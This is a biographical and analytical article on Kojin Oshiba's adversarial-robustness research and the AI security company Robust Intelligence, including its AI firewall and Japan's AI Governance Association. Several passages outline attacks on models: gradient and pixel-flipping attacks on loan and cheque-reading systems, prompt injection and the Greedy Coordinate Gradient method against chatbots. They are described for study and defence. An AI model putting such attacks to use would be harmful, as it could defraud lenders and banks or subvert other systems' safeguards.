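# Kojin Oshiba: from Harvard to Robust Intelligence and Cisco

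## Harvard and the research with Yaron Singer, 2014 to 2019

Kojin Oshiba (born 1995) is a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur from Tokyo. In 2019 he and his Harvard professor, Yaron Singer, founded Robust Intelligence, a company that sold tests and protections for AI models. Cisco, the American networking company, bought it in 2024, and Oshiba moved to Cisco. His student research and the company's product both addressed the same technical problem: a slight change to an input can make an accurate model fail.

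### Education and the meeting with Singer

The public sources on Oshiba's student years are short profiles, and most of their content probably comes from Oshiba himself. Two of them, SVJP's *Kojin Oshiba* and Gold House's *Kojin Oshiba*, share whole sentences. The most informative is a January 2023 interview profile in Weekly BCN, a Japanese trade paper for the IT industry. Oshiba went to Kaisei, a high school in Tokyo, and entered Harvard in 2014, where he first studied social philosophy. Then he met Yusuke Narita, an economist at Yale, and came to think that changing society takes data more than theory. He told the paper that he had changed only his means, not his aim. He graduated in 2019 with a degree in computer science and statistics.

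While still a student, Oshiba also helped open the Japanese branch of QuantCo, an AI consultancy. Weekly BCN mentions the branch without naming the company, but *Robust Intelligence*, a company profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle, says he co-founded QuantCo's Tokyo branch while at Harvard. A podcast description on Podchaser places this in a gap year, which would also explain why he finished in 2019 after entering in 2014. Its phrase "co-founding QuantCo at Tokyo" could mean that he founded the company itself, but the other two accounts support only his role in starting the branch. The three accounts agree on the substance, but none is strong evidence about job titles (the jobs site also says Singer took his doctorate at Harvard, when he took it at Berkeley).

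The main source for the meeting with Singer is Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a friendly account based on interviews with both men and published by Sequoia Capital, the company's first investor, on its website. Singer had become interested in the weaknesses of machine learning as a doctoral student, when he ran a start-up, Bidwave, that worked out what to pay people for posting advertisements on social media. His algorithms kept giving wrong answers because they treated a model's predictions as facts. He explained the problem to Warner using the example of a route planner. The algorithm may find the fastest path through a table of travel times, but those times are guesses.

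Oshiba, then an undergraduate, got special permission to join Singer's graduate seminar and sat in the front row. Singer first noticed him when Oshiba led a workshop on TensorFlow, Google's open-source software for building neural networks, and the two soon began to write papers together. Oshiba remembered the work as "incubating ideas together" rather than writing code the professor handed him. Warner gives no date for the seminar, but it was almost certainly no later than 2018, the year of their first joint paper.

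### How a small change fools a model

That first paper dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. Robustness is how far a model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs or when they differ from its training data. Researchers had first studied adversarial examples mostly in image recognition, where they could add noise too faint to matter to a person and get a model to label a photograph wrongly with high confidence.

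Suppose a lender uses a simple model that scores applicants by adding up 44 features, each multiplied by a weight of plus or minus 0.5. Someone then shifts every feature by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift changes the score by only 0.05, but together they lower it by 44 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.2. If the directions were random, most of the shifts would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.3. So a model can withstand ordinary noise and still fail under a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

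For small changes to its input, a neural network behaves much like a simple sum. An attacker with access to the network can calculate its gradient, which gives, for each feature, the direction in which a small change would increase the model's error and how quickly the error would rise. The attacker can then easily choose a change that raises the error.

### The 2018 loan paper

*Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (2018) moved this problem from image recognition to lending. Suproteem Sarkar, Daniel Giebisch and Oshiba contributed equally, with Singer as the fourth author, and they presented the work at a workshop on AI in financial services at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They knew of no earlier work on adversarial attacks and defences for deep learning in finance. The motive for an attack is clearer in lending than with photographs, because an applicant could get a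 cheaper loan by slightly altering a few figures.

They used 421,095 applications submitted in 2015 to LendingClub, an online lending platform. LendingClub gave each applicant a grade from A, with interest of roughly 5 to 8%, down to G, at 25 to 29%. Moving to a neighbouring grade could change the rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. LendingClub's own model was proprietary, so the team trained a neural network to stand in for it. The network predicted the grade from 44 continuous features, such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio, and 6 discrete ones, such as the applicant's state. It was right on 94.46% of the test cases. A model like this, which outputs a label, score or forecast, is now called predictive AI.

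They then attacked the network in four ways. The fast gradient sign method changes every feature once, by the same amount, in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent repeats this step, recalculating the gradient each time and capping the total change. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack focuses on the features that most shift the prediction towards a chosen wrong label. The team devised the fourth method, which needs no gradient. They raised or lowered each feature by a fixed percentage, one at a time, to find which flipped the most grades, and then changed only the best one or two. They meant this to approximate an applicant who knows nothing about the network and can change a couple of entries on a form.

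Changing each feature by an average of 1.3% made the network misclassify 95% of inputs. The crude attack also worked well. Its one-feature version changed only the loan-to-income ratio, which an applicant could shift by rounding either number.

For the defence, the team wanted a classifier that would hold up under whichever perturbation suited it least. Training against a single attack does not achieve that, because an attacker can switch to another. The objective is therefore a min-max:

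$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,m\}} L_i(h)$$

Here $h$ is a classifier from the available set $\mathcal{H}$, and $L_i(h)$ is its loss, a measure of its errors, under perturbation $i$. The goal is to choose the classifier whose largest loss across the perturbations is smallest.

To approach this goal, they used a procedure that Singer had published in 2017 with Robert Chen, Brendan Lucier and Vasilis Syrgkanis. It first trains a network with equal weight on every condition, here the unaltered data and five perturbations, including two versions of the team's own attack. It then measures the loss under each condition, puts more weight on those with higher loss and trains again. The final model keeps all the networks and chooses among them with equal probability. Over ten rounds, the worst-case loss fell from 1.0 to 0.6, and worst-case accuracy rose from about 50% to 70%.

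The baseline for that gain was trained on the same conditions in fixed equal shares, so the improvement comes from the reweighting. A theorem also guarantees that the procedure's worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best attainable, plus an error of $\sqrt{2\log(m)/T}$ after $T$ rounds with $m$ conditions. With six conditions and ten rounds, that error is about 0.6, as large as the final loss. The theorem therefore guarantees very little at this scale, and the evidence for the procedure is mainly the measured result. An accuracy of 70% still means three wrong grades in ten under the worst perturbation, compared with about one in eighteen on clean data.

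The 95% figure needs more qualification than the defence does. It applies to the stand-in network; nobody tested LendingClub's own system. It also counts any wrong grade, better or worse. In Sarkar and colleagues' example, three changes of up to 4% move an applicant from A to B, which would cost that applicant money. Most important, the gradient attacks could alter all 44 continuous features, including the credit score, which applicants do not enter themselves. The team did not test which changes a real applicant could make or what misreporting would cost, and left both to future work. They also left open whether the model was easier to fool for some groups of people than for others.

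### What later studies of credit models found

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) studied the first of those questions using nearly 400,000 LendingClub loans. Their models predicted whether a borrower would repay, whereas the 2018 models predicted the grade the lender would assign, so the results are not directly comparable. They let the gradient attacks change only a few features that an applicant might plausibly influence, chiefly annual income, debt-to-income ratio, and the balance and utilisation of revolving credit. Their main measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random good loan above a random bad one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

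Under these limits, the score for logistic regression, the simplest of their three models, fell from 0.904 to 0.862. The scores for the neural network and the transformer fell by similar amounts. In a tuning run with no limit on which features could change, attacks of the same strength had lowered the score to between 0.74 and 0.78, so much of the damage in an unconstrained test comes from changes that no applicant could make. The damage under the limits is moderate, but a lender would notice it, because the share of defaults that logistic regression caught dropped from 76% to 65%.

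The later work supports the 2018 paper's approach to defence. Models trained against gradient attacks resisted those attacks but gained little against cruder corruption of the data. Training on a mixture gave the most balanced protection. In their survey of earlier research, Niewzwaag and colleagues oddly credit the 2018 paper with several attacks but not with mixed training and testing, although it trained on a mixture and compared classifiers across perturbation types. They also warn about their best results. Some of their models scored higher on attacked data than on clean data, up to 0.98, because every attack shifted the features by a fixed amount and the model learned to recognise the shift. Real applicants' changes would be less regular, and the attacks do not capture the checks a lender makes or the incentives behind actual fraud.

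Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, found that small changes to the inputs of a credit default model cut the same ranking measure from 0.735 to 0.658 and raised the expected loss on the portfolio by about 5%. Adversarial training raised the score under attack only to 0.666. This is weaker evidence, from one independent researcher working with an unnamed dataset, but it supports the same conclusion. The basic finding of 2018 has held up, though its most striking number probably overstates what an applicant filling out a form by hand could do.

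### Predicting what people choose

Oshiba's other paper from the Harvard years, *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation* (Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer, 2019), is about predicting which item a person will pick from a list, such as a flight from a page of search results. It is unrelated to security.

The usual method gives each item a score and turns the scores into probabilities, with higher-scoring items more likely. Its weakness is that the odds between two items must stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a site shows 100 travellers a direct flight and a cheaper one with a stop, and 40 choose the direct flight while 60 choose the cheaper one. The odds of choosing the cheaper flight over the direct one are 1.5. The site then adds a second one-stop flight, practically identical to the first. If those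 odds must stay at 1.5 and the two one-stop flights are equally attractive, the shares become 25% for the direct flight and 37.5% for each of the others. The method therefore predicts that more than a third of the direct flight's customers would switch to a near-copy of the flight they had already turned down.

Real travellers would more likely split 40 for the direct flight and 30 for each of the other two. The odds of the original cheap flight against the direct one would then be 0.75, and the direct flight would have overtaken it as the most popular. A model that scores each item on its own cannot reproduce that reversal, however many layers the network has, because each score still depends only on the item itself.

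Rosenfeld and colleagues let the score depend on the whole set. Their model calculates several scores for each item, which one might think of as price, comfort and so on, although the model learns them from data and nobody names them. It then uses the set in two places. It compares each item with a reference point that it derives from everything on the page, and it sets the weight of each score according to what else is available. In symbols,

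$$g(x,s) = \langle w(s), \varphi(x,s) \rangle$$

where $x$ is the item, $s$ the set, $\varphi(x,s)$ the item's scores relative to the set, and $w(s)$ the weights. Take one flight off the page and both parts can change, so the predicted choice can change as well. The comparison step also treats losses and gains relative to the reference point differently, an idea from the psychology of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

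Building on earlier work in economics, the three researchers proved that with enough scores the model can express any pattern of choice. A model this flexible could fit noise, so they also derived bounds on how far its error on new data can exceed its error on the training sample. They used 24 scores, but the first four produced about 90% of the gain in accuracy.

They tested the model on flight bookings from Amadeus, hotel searches from Expedia and news recommendations from Outbrain, keeping only cases where the user clicked on exactly one item. They used 10,000 examples in each trial and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a method's first guess was the item the user clicked, for sets of up to 10 flights, 10 hotels or 12 news items.

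| Method | Flights | Hotels | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-dependent aggregation | 45.42 | 31.49 | 38.04 |
| SVMRank (scores each item alone) | 40.27 | 31.28 | 37.68 |
| Multinomial logit (scores each item alone) | 38.42 | 30.06 | 37.74 |
| Deep Sets (general network over sets) | 40.36 | 29.87 | 37.51 |
| Simple rule on price or quality | 36.44 | 17.92 | 24.17 |
| Random guess | 25.15 | 14.13 | 22.21 |

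The new model has the highest average in every column, but it is clearly ahead only on flights, where it beats the nearest rival by about five points. Its leads of 0.2 points on hotels and 0.3 on news are each the same size as their standard errors, so they are too small to be conclusive. Dropping the independence constraint did not help much by itself. On hotels, SVMRank, which satisfies the constraint, beat all the rival methods that do not. Even on flights, the gain required both the set-dependent weights and the set-dependent comparison, since versions with only one of them stayed just under 40%.

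The paper's analysis suggests that the model's flexibility contributed to its gains where it predicted better. The researchers removed items from a set one at a time and counted how often the predicted choice changed. Their model's predictions changed mostly in cases that multinomial logit got wrong, and seldom in cases it got right. The predictions of Deep Sets, which has no built-in assumptions about how people choose, changed far more often.

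The paper appeared in the 2020 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, according to the publication list *Kojin Oshiba*. By then Oshiba, its second author, was no longer pursuing a research post. He told Weekly BCN that he had wanted one until shortly before he graduated, and then decided to start a company with Singer.

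## Founding and building Robust Intelligence, 2019 to 2022

### The decision to start a company

Singer had won tenure early and wanted to see his research in use. At the end of a semester he called Oshiba into his office and asked him to start a company. Oshiba told Warner that he said yes before asking for any details. The two had not yet decided what the company would do.

They returned to the weakness they had been studying. Oshiba reasoned that because AI models are only very powerful algorithms, people who knew how to find the limits of algorithms could also find the limits of AI. The two assumed that AI would keep growing exponentially and that nobody could expand it responsibly without a way to secure it. They concluded that AI security would become a market worth billions of dollars.

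AI's risks could create a market only if the companies exposed to them noticed them and set money aside, and in 2019 hardly any did. Oshiba told Weekly BCN that around 2018 the public saw AI as a magic box that could do anything. He expected that companies would eventually have to face its risks, and he followed the advice of Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to "live in the future and build what's missing". The founders were early, and they nearly lost the company as a result.

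Most accounts, including Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*, name two founders, Singer and Oshiba. The start-up database entry Seedtable's *Yaron Singer* adds Eric Balkanski and Alexander Rilee. The longer list has some support, since both men signed a 2020 research paper as members of the company, and the Israeli business paper Globes reported in December 2021, in *Robust Intelligence to expand Israel activities after raising $30m*, that Singer had founded it with Harvard "students", in the plural. But the company's own introductory page, *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*, lists only Singer and Oshiba under "Our Founders". Balkanski and Rilee were probably early colleagues whom the database listed as founders by mistake.

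The same page describes Singer as chief executive and Oshiba only as a co-founder. Press coverage in these years was mostly about Singer, and Globes did not mention Oshiba by name. There is therefore little public evidence of how the two divided the work.

Robust Intelligence was founded in California in the summer of 2019, according to Singer's January 2022 interview in Calcalist, *The man who’s restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*. When Cisco bought the company in 2024, Calcalist and FinTech Global's *Cisco enhances AI security capabilities with Robust Intelligence acquisition* both gave the year as 2021. That date is wrong, since the company had already published research and made its first sale in 2020.

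### Fooling software that reads black-and-white images

The best evidence of Oshiba's technical work at the young company is a 2020 paper he wrote with Balkanski, Chase, Rilee, Singer and one other author. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* extended work on adversarial examples from loan applications and colour photographs to images made only of black and white pixels.

Such images matter because software that reads cheques, invoices or licence plates often converts the picture to pure black and white first. An attacker can hide changes to a colour photograph in faint noise, but a black-and-white pixel either flips or stays as it is. This leaves the attacker far fewer options and makes a stray dot easy to see. Even so, the team found that flipping a few pixels could change what the software read.

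The team first tested a network that read 99% of handwritten digits correctly. By flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels in each image, they made it misread 80% of the digits they attacked. They then attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for reading printed text, using 100 images of four-letter English words that it had read correctly. They counted a misreading only if the result was another word in the English dictionary, so reading "one" as "oe" did not qualify. Changing a single pixel was enough for about half of the images. Using four-letter words probably helped, because many are one letter away from another word.

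Cheques were harder. The team licensed commercial software from firms that supply most of the major US banks, which use it for deposits by mobile phone. A cheque gives the amount twice, in figures and in words. Separate models read the two, and the software flags the cheque if they disagree, so an attack has to produce the same wrong amount in both places. It did so on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. In one case the software read a cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both readings. (Balkanski and colleagues also report that 76.5% of the successes were high-confidence errors. No whole number out of 19 gives that percentage, so one of the counts must be off.)

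This is stronger evidence than the loan paper's, because the team attacked software that banks used rather than a stand-in. It still does not show that a fraudster could have cashed the cheques. The high-confidence successes took about 10,000 queries per cheque on average, and the team could see the software's confidence scores, which a bank's app would not normally show a depositor. The paper cites $1.3 billion in cheque fraud losses in 2018 to show what was at stake, but that figure covers cheque fraud in general.

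The paper also contains a theorem that points the other way. For images of $d$ pixels and $m$ possible labels, there is a simple classifier for which every label has at least one image that keeps its label however an attacker changes up to

$$\frac{d}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2d\log m}}{2}$$

of its pixels. For an image the size of those digits, with ten labels, that comes to about 166 pixels, a fifth of the picture.

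The classifier in the proof has one template for each label and picks the template that matches the image at the most pixels. Random templates differ from one another at about half of their pixels. If an image is identical to one template, an attacker has to flip half of the pixels where that template differs from another, or about a quarter of the image, to make both match equally well. The subtracted term allows for pairs of templates that happen to be more alike than usual.

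The guarantee covers only the best-protected image for each label. For a randomly chosen image, a companion theorem about a two-label classifier guarantees resistance to $\sqrt{d}/8$ pixel changes on average, which is 3.5 pixels at this image size. Neither classifier has learned to read. The theorems do establish that no attack is guaranteed to succeed against every possible classifier by changing only a few pixels. Tesseract and the bank software were fragile because of how they worked, and black-and-white images do not make such fragility inevitable.

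### The first customers

Almost all the inside details about the company's first two years come from Warner's profile for Sequoia, an investor in the company. Warner credits one of Sequoia's own partners with seeing the point before others did.

In late 2019 Singer prepared a pilot for JPMorgan Chase that exposed weaknesses in the bank's predictive AI. The bank turned him down after one of its engineers concluded that it didn't currently need such a product. Around the same time Singer met Bill Coughran, a Sequoia partner and former vice-president of engineering at Google who already believed that AI was vulnerable. Coughran invested and introduced Singer to JPMorgan's head of AI and quantum security, who thought the need would arrive sooner than most people expected. In February 2020 he told Singer that he would have a budget in six months, but the pandemic began a month later and the bank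 held back. Warner also blames high interest rates and inflation, but US interest rates were close to zero for most of 2020 and inflation took off only in 2021.

Robust Intelligence made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, after a cold approach on LinkedIn. It sold an AI firewall, software that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks or flags any that break its rules. The firewall did not exist yet. The founders had used Figma, a design program, to make a mock-up that looked like a working product. Oshiba remembered thinking, "Shit, now we have to make this work." Warner writes that Expedia went ahead despite the product's early stage because nobody else offered anything similar, but she leaves it unclear whether Expedia knew it had seen only a mock-up.

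Expedia's models predicted whether a customer would buy a room or a ticket at a given price. The firewall had to assess the accuracy of those predictions and test the models for vulnerabilities. Expedia supplied enough sample data to try out the technology but not enough to get it working at scale, so the founders hoped the contract would take a long time to negotiate.

Three months before the delivery date, seven of the twelve employees left, discouraged that a year and a half of work had brought in only one customer. Singer and Oshiba met at a picnic table near the San Francisco office to decide whether to continue or return the investors' money. They continued, and the remaining five people delivered to Expedia on time. JPMorgan Chase then came back, and Deloitte, Intuit and the US government also became customers.

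Other reports from the time do not easily fit this story. Global Venturing's *Robust Intelligence grasps $14m*, which covered the company's first funding announcement, reported 15 employees and 10 clients. The difference in staff is small and may only reflect different dates. The difference between ten clients and one customer is harder to explain, unless the ten included companies that were trying the technology without paying. Warner's version, with one customer and everything at risk, is also more dramatic, though the founders had no obvious reason to understate their early sales when speaking to her.

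By December 2021 the company had about 50 developers and dozens of clients, including PayPal and the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, according to Calcalist's *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global* (2021). If the seven resignations came around the start of that year, as Warner's account implies, the workforce had grown about tenfold within months. Singer told Calcalist that his staff emailed companies they had never met, showed them failures in their own systems and signed them up within three or four weeks. The article also reports sales in the tens of millions of dollars, which is hard to believe for a company that had recently had one customer, and Calcalist provides no financial accounts to support the figure.

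### From outside attackers to a company's own mistakes

By the time the company recovered, it was selling something different from what its founders had first planned. Oshiba told Weekly BCN in 2023 that he and Singer had expected demand for security, meaning protection of models against outside threats. Early customers also wanted a way to monitor internal risks, he said, because their executives worried more about mistakes by their own engineers and data scientists than about outsiders.

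Warner's account of the Expedia sale supports him. Expedia's vice-president of data science wanted the product for quality assurance, perhaps even more than for security. He had many researchers with doctorates who were excellent at their subjects but weak at programming, and he hoped the software would find faults in their models.

Robust Intelligence therefore moved to AI risk management, which means testing and monitoring models for errors, bias and attacks from development through use. Oshiba said the resulting platform worked with most common kinds of model, whether they processed images or language.

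One such test checks whether a model's results change when only the capitalization of its input changes. Suppose a bank's fraud model scores money transfers partly by the country they come from, and it learned from records that give the country as "US". If the bank later adds records from another system that writes "us", the model may treat this as a value it has never met. A test can change only the capital letters in transfers the model has already scored and run them again. If the scores change, the model fails. In its 2021 funding announcement, Robust Intelligence wrote that it had seen a class of fraud models give entirely different results after this change.

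This is the robustness problem Oshiba studied as a student, but without an attacker. The input changed only because two databases followed different conventions. A formatting error like this can do as much damage as an attack because it can turn an input into something entirely different.

A bad input may not affect a model's results, because the model may not use the field that contains it. Singer explained in a 2023 interview on the podcast What's Your Problem, *How To Make AI Safer & More Reliable*, that the software therefore measured how much each fault changed the results, in addition to finding the faults. He said customers ran into such errors all the time, and that at Expedia prices had been entered as yen instead of dollars.

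By the end of 2021, the platform had two main parts. SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) describes a tool that ran hundreds of tests before a model went into use, and a firewall that monitored the model afterwards. The company claimed that the tests could do in a few hours what sometimes took months. Robust Intelligence's later guide for job applicants also describes continuous testing, which showed customers when a model needed retraining and helped them find the cause of a failure.

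Testing a model before release is not enough, because conditions can change after it is trained. Singer's favourite example was Zillow, an American property company that closed its home-buying business in 2021 after its pricing model went badly wrong. He argued that the model had learned from sales before the pandemic, when houses sold at a different pace, and that his firewall could have caught the problem in advance. It is plausible that the firewall would have detected the change, since software can easily notice that houses are taking longer to sell. But Zillow was not a customer, so nobody tested the claim, and a warning would have helped only if Zillow's managers had acted on it.

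The company's interests also widened to include fairness. Fast Company Middle East's *This company’s software is designed to protect against AI disasters* describes tests of a model's fairness as well as its performance and security. It also reports that the company helped fund a bug bounty on AI bias, a contest with rewards for finding flaws.

### Funding and the reported totals

Robust Intelligence announced three rounds of investment. According to Calcalist, Sequoia led a $3 million seed round before the pandemic and an $11 million Series A round that closed in March 2020. The company announced both later that year as a combined $14 million. In December 2021 Tiger Global, a New York investment firm, led a $30 million Series B round, in which Sequoia, Harpoon and Engineering Capital also invested. Calcalist later put the company's valuation in that round at more than $200 million.

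These rounds add up to $44 million, the total in SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*. Welcome to the Jungle gives $58 million over four rounds. The $14 million difference equals the seed and Series A money combined, so the site almost certainly counted that money twice, first as separate rounds and then as one sum.

The $60 million figure appears in Oshiba's own biographies, such as the one from SVJP. It could be the mistaken $58 million rounded up, or it could include money that the company never announced as a round. Cisco had been investing through its venture arm for two years before the purchase, according to CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup*, which means from about 2022, after the Series B. The guide for job applicants also lists In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, as an investor,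 but the Series B announcement does not. Neither Cisco's nor In-Q-Tel's contribution is public. Together they would have had to invest about $16 million to bring the total to $60 million. That is possible for a company of this size, but the rounds the company announced add up to only $44 million.

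## Generative AI, Japan and the sale to Cisco, 2023 to 2024

### A client's doubt and a new product

Weekly BCN published its interview with Oshiba on 6 January 2023. The paper noted that the research firm CB Insights had twice listed Robust Intelligence among the world's 100 most promising AI start-ups. By the end of the month, a large prospective client had begun to doubt whether the company's platform was still relevant.

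Warner tells the story mostly from Singer's side. Singer was in Las Vegas with his staff, about to sign a seven-figure contract with a consulting and systems integration company, when the company's managing director of AI phoned him. The company's chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where people had talked mostly about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. These models are a form of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, but Robust Intelligence had built its product for predictive AI.

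Singer told Warner that all the other customers put their plans on hold too, because they would not spend money on older kinds of AI and did not yet know what they would build with the new kind. He gave no figures, so it is unclear how much business the company lost.

Singer proposed a team of two engineers, led by Oshiba, and gave it six weeks to build a working prototype of an AI firewall for generative AI. The company would then release a new version every six weeks, adding tests, protections and staff each time. Within six months everyone at the company was working on the new product. Warner does not say whether the prototype was ready on time, but her account is the clearest evidence of Oshiba's role at the company. He ran the engineering project on which its survival depended, while Singer dealt with the clients and set the direction.

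Singer met the first paying customer for the new firewall, a Fortune 100 company, at a Cisco conference where Robust Intelligence had been invited to speak. A pilot found major weaknesses in the customer's system. It also drew attention to fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own examples. Companies did this to make models more accurate or cheaper to run, but it could also weaken the developer's built-in safeguards. The customer extended its contract after seeing the results.

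In 2024 the company also advised on the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Singer said his team had found that anyone could extract complete articles from models like ChatGPT. Warner does not say which side asked for the advice or how the team extracted the articles, so this claim rests on Singer's word.

### How the firewall handles one request

Suppose a travel company has a chatbot that can look up customers' bookings. A customer types a question, and the chatbot's software sends it to the firewall before the model receives it.

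The firewall first checks for prompt injection, which is text written to make a model ignore its developer's instructions and follow the attacker's. This can work because a language model receives both sets of instructions as text and cannot reliably tell which to obey. The firewall also looks for personal data, such as a card number that the travel company does not want to send to an outside model, and for requests meant to overload the system. If it finds a problem, it blocks or flags the message.

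If the message passes, the chatbot may look up the customer's booking or a page of company policy and give it to the model along with the question. This makes the answer more useful but also gives the model access to private information. Robust Intelligence worked with the database company MongoDB on this setup, and BigDATAwire reported that the firewall would check both the model's inputs and its outputs.

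The model then writes an answer, which the firewall checks before the customer sees it. It checks for abusive or otherwise harmful content, personal data such as another traveller's passport number, and factual inconsistencies such as a refund offer that company policy does not allow. This second check matters even when the question was harmless, because a model can produce a false refund policy without anyone attacking it. The firewall then passes or blocks the answer. Robust Intelligence (2023) described a dashboard that counted the flagged inputs and outputs and showed why they were flagged.

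According to Robust Intelligence's *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall*, clients could set some of the rules themselves, including how much explicit language to tolerate and what counted as sensitive information. The company could also attack a client's model before release and use the weaknesses it found to write rules for that model. One of its attack methods, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses a model's gradient to choose changes to a prompt. The gradient attacks in Oshiba's loan paper use the same basic idea to change loan figures.

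The earlier firewall could check a model's inputs and outputs against simple rules, because a model such as a fraud detector receives a fixed set of fields and returns a score. A chatbot can accept and return almost any text, and a question often has many acceptable answers. The new firewall therefore had to assess the meaning of the text, which it could get wrong.

The change also brought the company closer to its founders' original plan to protect models against attackers. Any user of a public chatbot can try to attack it. The new product still dealt with mistakes, since a false answer can harm a business even if no one provoked it, but security was again a large part of what the company sold.

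The company and Sequoia described the product as the industry's first AI firewall. That may be right for predictive AI, given the sale to Expedia in 2020, but the product soon had competitors in generative AI. On its product page, the company mentions flaws it found in Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, and in September 2023 Armilla AI (2023) announced "the first truly intelligent firewall" for generative AI. Critics object that attackers can find ways past a filter, and defenders usually reply that a firewall is only one layer of protection.

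### Japan and the Tokyo summit

Robust Intelligence was doing business in Japan by December 2021, when its clients included the insurer Tokio Marine. It later worked with the Japanese technology company NEC to evaluate NEC's own Japanese language model and reduce its risks. In March 2024 Robust Intelligence (2024) announced a partnership with Hitachi Solutions, a Japanese IT company, to support AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks that an organisation or state uses to direct the development and use of AI.

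Oshiba represented the company in the Japanese press and at the 2023 AI Risk Management Summit, its largest reported event in Japan. These accounts show his public role but little of his daily work in the Japanese business.

Executives from 46 organisations, including Mizuho, Rakuten and SoftBank, attended the summit in Tokyo, according to Robust Intelligence, which hosted it. Masaaki Taira, a member of parliament who chaired the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's project team on AI, gave the opening remarks. Singer divided AI risks into operational, ethical and security risks and recommended that companies write a policy, test their models automatically, put a firewall around them and automate reports on the risks they find. Robust Intelligence sold software for testing and protecting models, so the advice also promoted its products.

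Oshiba gave the closing remarks, reflecting on the day's discussions of AI risk management, policy and governance. The company's account does not quote him. It ends with the argument that no organisation can deal with AI's risks alone. This may paraphrase his speech, but it appears as the company's own conclusion.

Speakers on a policy panel announced a new body, the AI Governance Association (AIGA). More than 25 companies had joined, including NEC, Fujitsu, Sompo and the banking group MUFG. Robust Intelligence would administer the association, help its members reach a common understanding of AI governance and contribute to its proposals for policymakers.

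### The AI Governance Association

The association was active before it became a legal entity. In 2024 it held study sessions where companies compared their practices, published a discussion paper on certifying AI governance and commented on government plans for AI guidelines, copyright and personal data. It incorporated in October 2024, weeks after Cisco completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence, and had 67 regular members at the time, according to the AI Governance Association's *AIGAのご紹介と「AIガバナンスナビ」から⾒える企業実務の課題* (2024). By November 2025 it had 126.

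The board list in Sakuma's (2025) presentation, *AIガバナンスをめぐる経営‧実務の現状と課題*, names Oshiba as one of the association's three representative directors, who can legally act on its behalf. The other two were Masashi Namatame of Tokio Marine and Hiroki Habuka, chief executive of the consultancy Smart Governance. Hiroaki Sakuma, the association's secretary-general, had also worked at Robust Intelligence.

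Robust Intelligence sold AI security and stood to gain if other companies decided they needed more of it, so it had a commercial interest in running an association that advised on the subject. It also reached the Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team both directly, by taking part in discussions under its own name, and through the association, which gave the team a presentation in February 2024.

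The association describes itself as a forum for everyone involved with AI and names trust among different stakeholders as one of its values. It claims to represent many interests, which does not make it independent of them. Incorporation gave it some formal checks: a general meeting, an accountant as auditor and a board of eight that includes Oshiba and executives from companies such as KDDI and Recruit.

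The connections remain despite those checks. Tokio Marine had been a client of Robust Intelligence. A biography in Sakuma's (2025) July presentation, *AIガバナンスの現在地点とプライバシーガバナンスとの関係*, shows that he also worked at Smart Governance, helping organisations set up technology governance. Two of the three representative directors therefore worked for businesses that could profit from the practices the association promoted.

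In September 2025, 37 member companies used the association's self-assessment tool to rate themselves on 36 items. Many had internal rules and people responsible for AI, but their technical defences against misuse and attacks lagged. In an earlier round, one company reported that it used models with built-in filters but had not installed another supplier's firewall or filtering tool, the kind of product Robust Intelligence had sold. The finding that technical defences lagged may well be accurate, since the companies rated themselves, but the association chose the questions.

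Its policy advice offers some evidence on the other side. In November 2025 it made a presentation to a government panel on the use of data. There Sakuma (2025), in *データ活⽤の基盤となるデータ‧AIガバナンスについて*, argued that rules should set goals without prescribing particular methods, and listed guardrails as one measure among many, including careful model selection and human oversight. A body that wanted only to sell firewalls would have little reason to recommend such flexible rules. The association did ask for incentives for companies that met governance standards, such as priority in some public purchasing. (Sakuma was also a policy adviser to the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that ran the panel.)

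The association argues that better governance would help Japanese companies use more AI. Its December 2025 presentation cited government figures showing that 55.2% of companies in Japan used generative AI in some part of their work, compared with 90.6% in the United States and 95.8% in China. That month's presentation also summarised a strategy report for company directors, to which the lawyer Ochiai (2025), in *Management Decision-Making and Governance in the AI Era*, had contributed as an expert. The report adjusts the return on an AI investment for risk:

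$$\text{adjusted return} = \frac{\text{after-tax operating profit} - pL}{\text{invested capital} + \text{cost of controls}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a loss and $L$ is its size. Suppose a company invests $100 million in an AI system that earns $12 million a year after tax and has a 20% chance each year of an incident costing $40 million. The expected loss is $8 million, so the adjusted return is 4%. If $5 million of controls cut the probability to 5%, the expected loss falls to $2 million and the return rises to 9.5%.

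The association acknowledges that the formula can somewhat overstate returns because it treats all spending on controls as capital. But the effect can be large. If the $5 million in the example is a yearly expense, the return is only 5%, ignoring any tax relief, and most of the gain disappears. The result also depends on the probability of a loss, which companies can seldom estimate well for a new technology. The formula can help directors compare options, but a supplier of controls could use it to justify almost any purchase by assuming a high enough risk.

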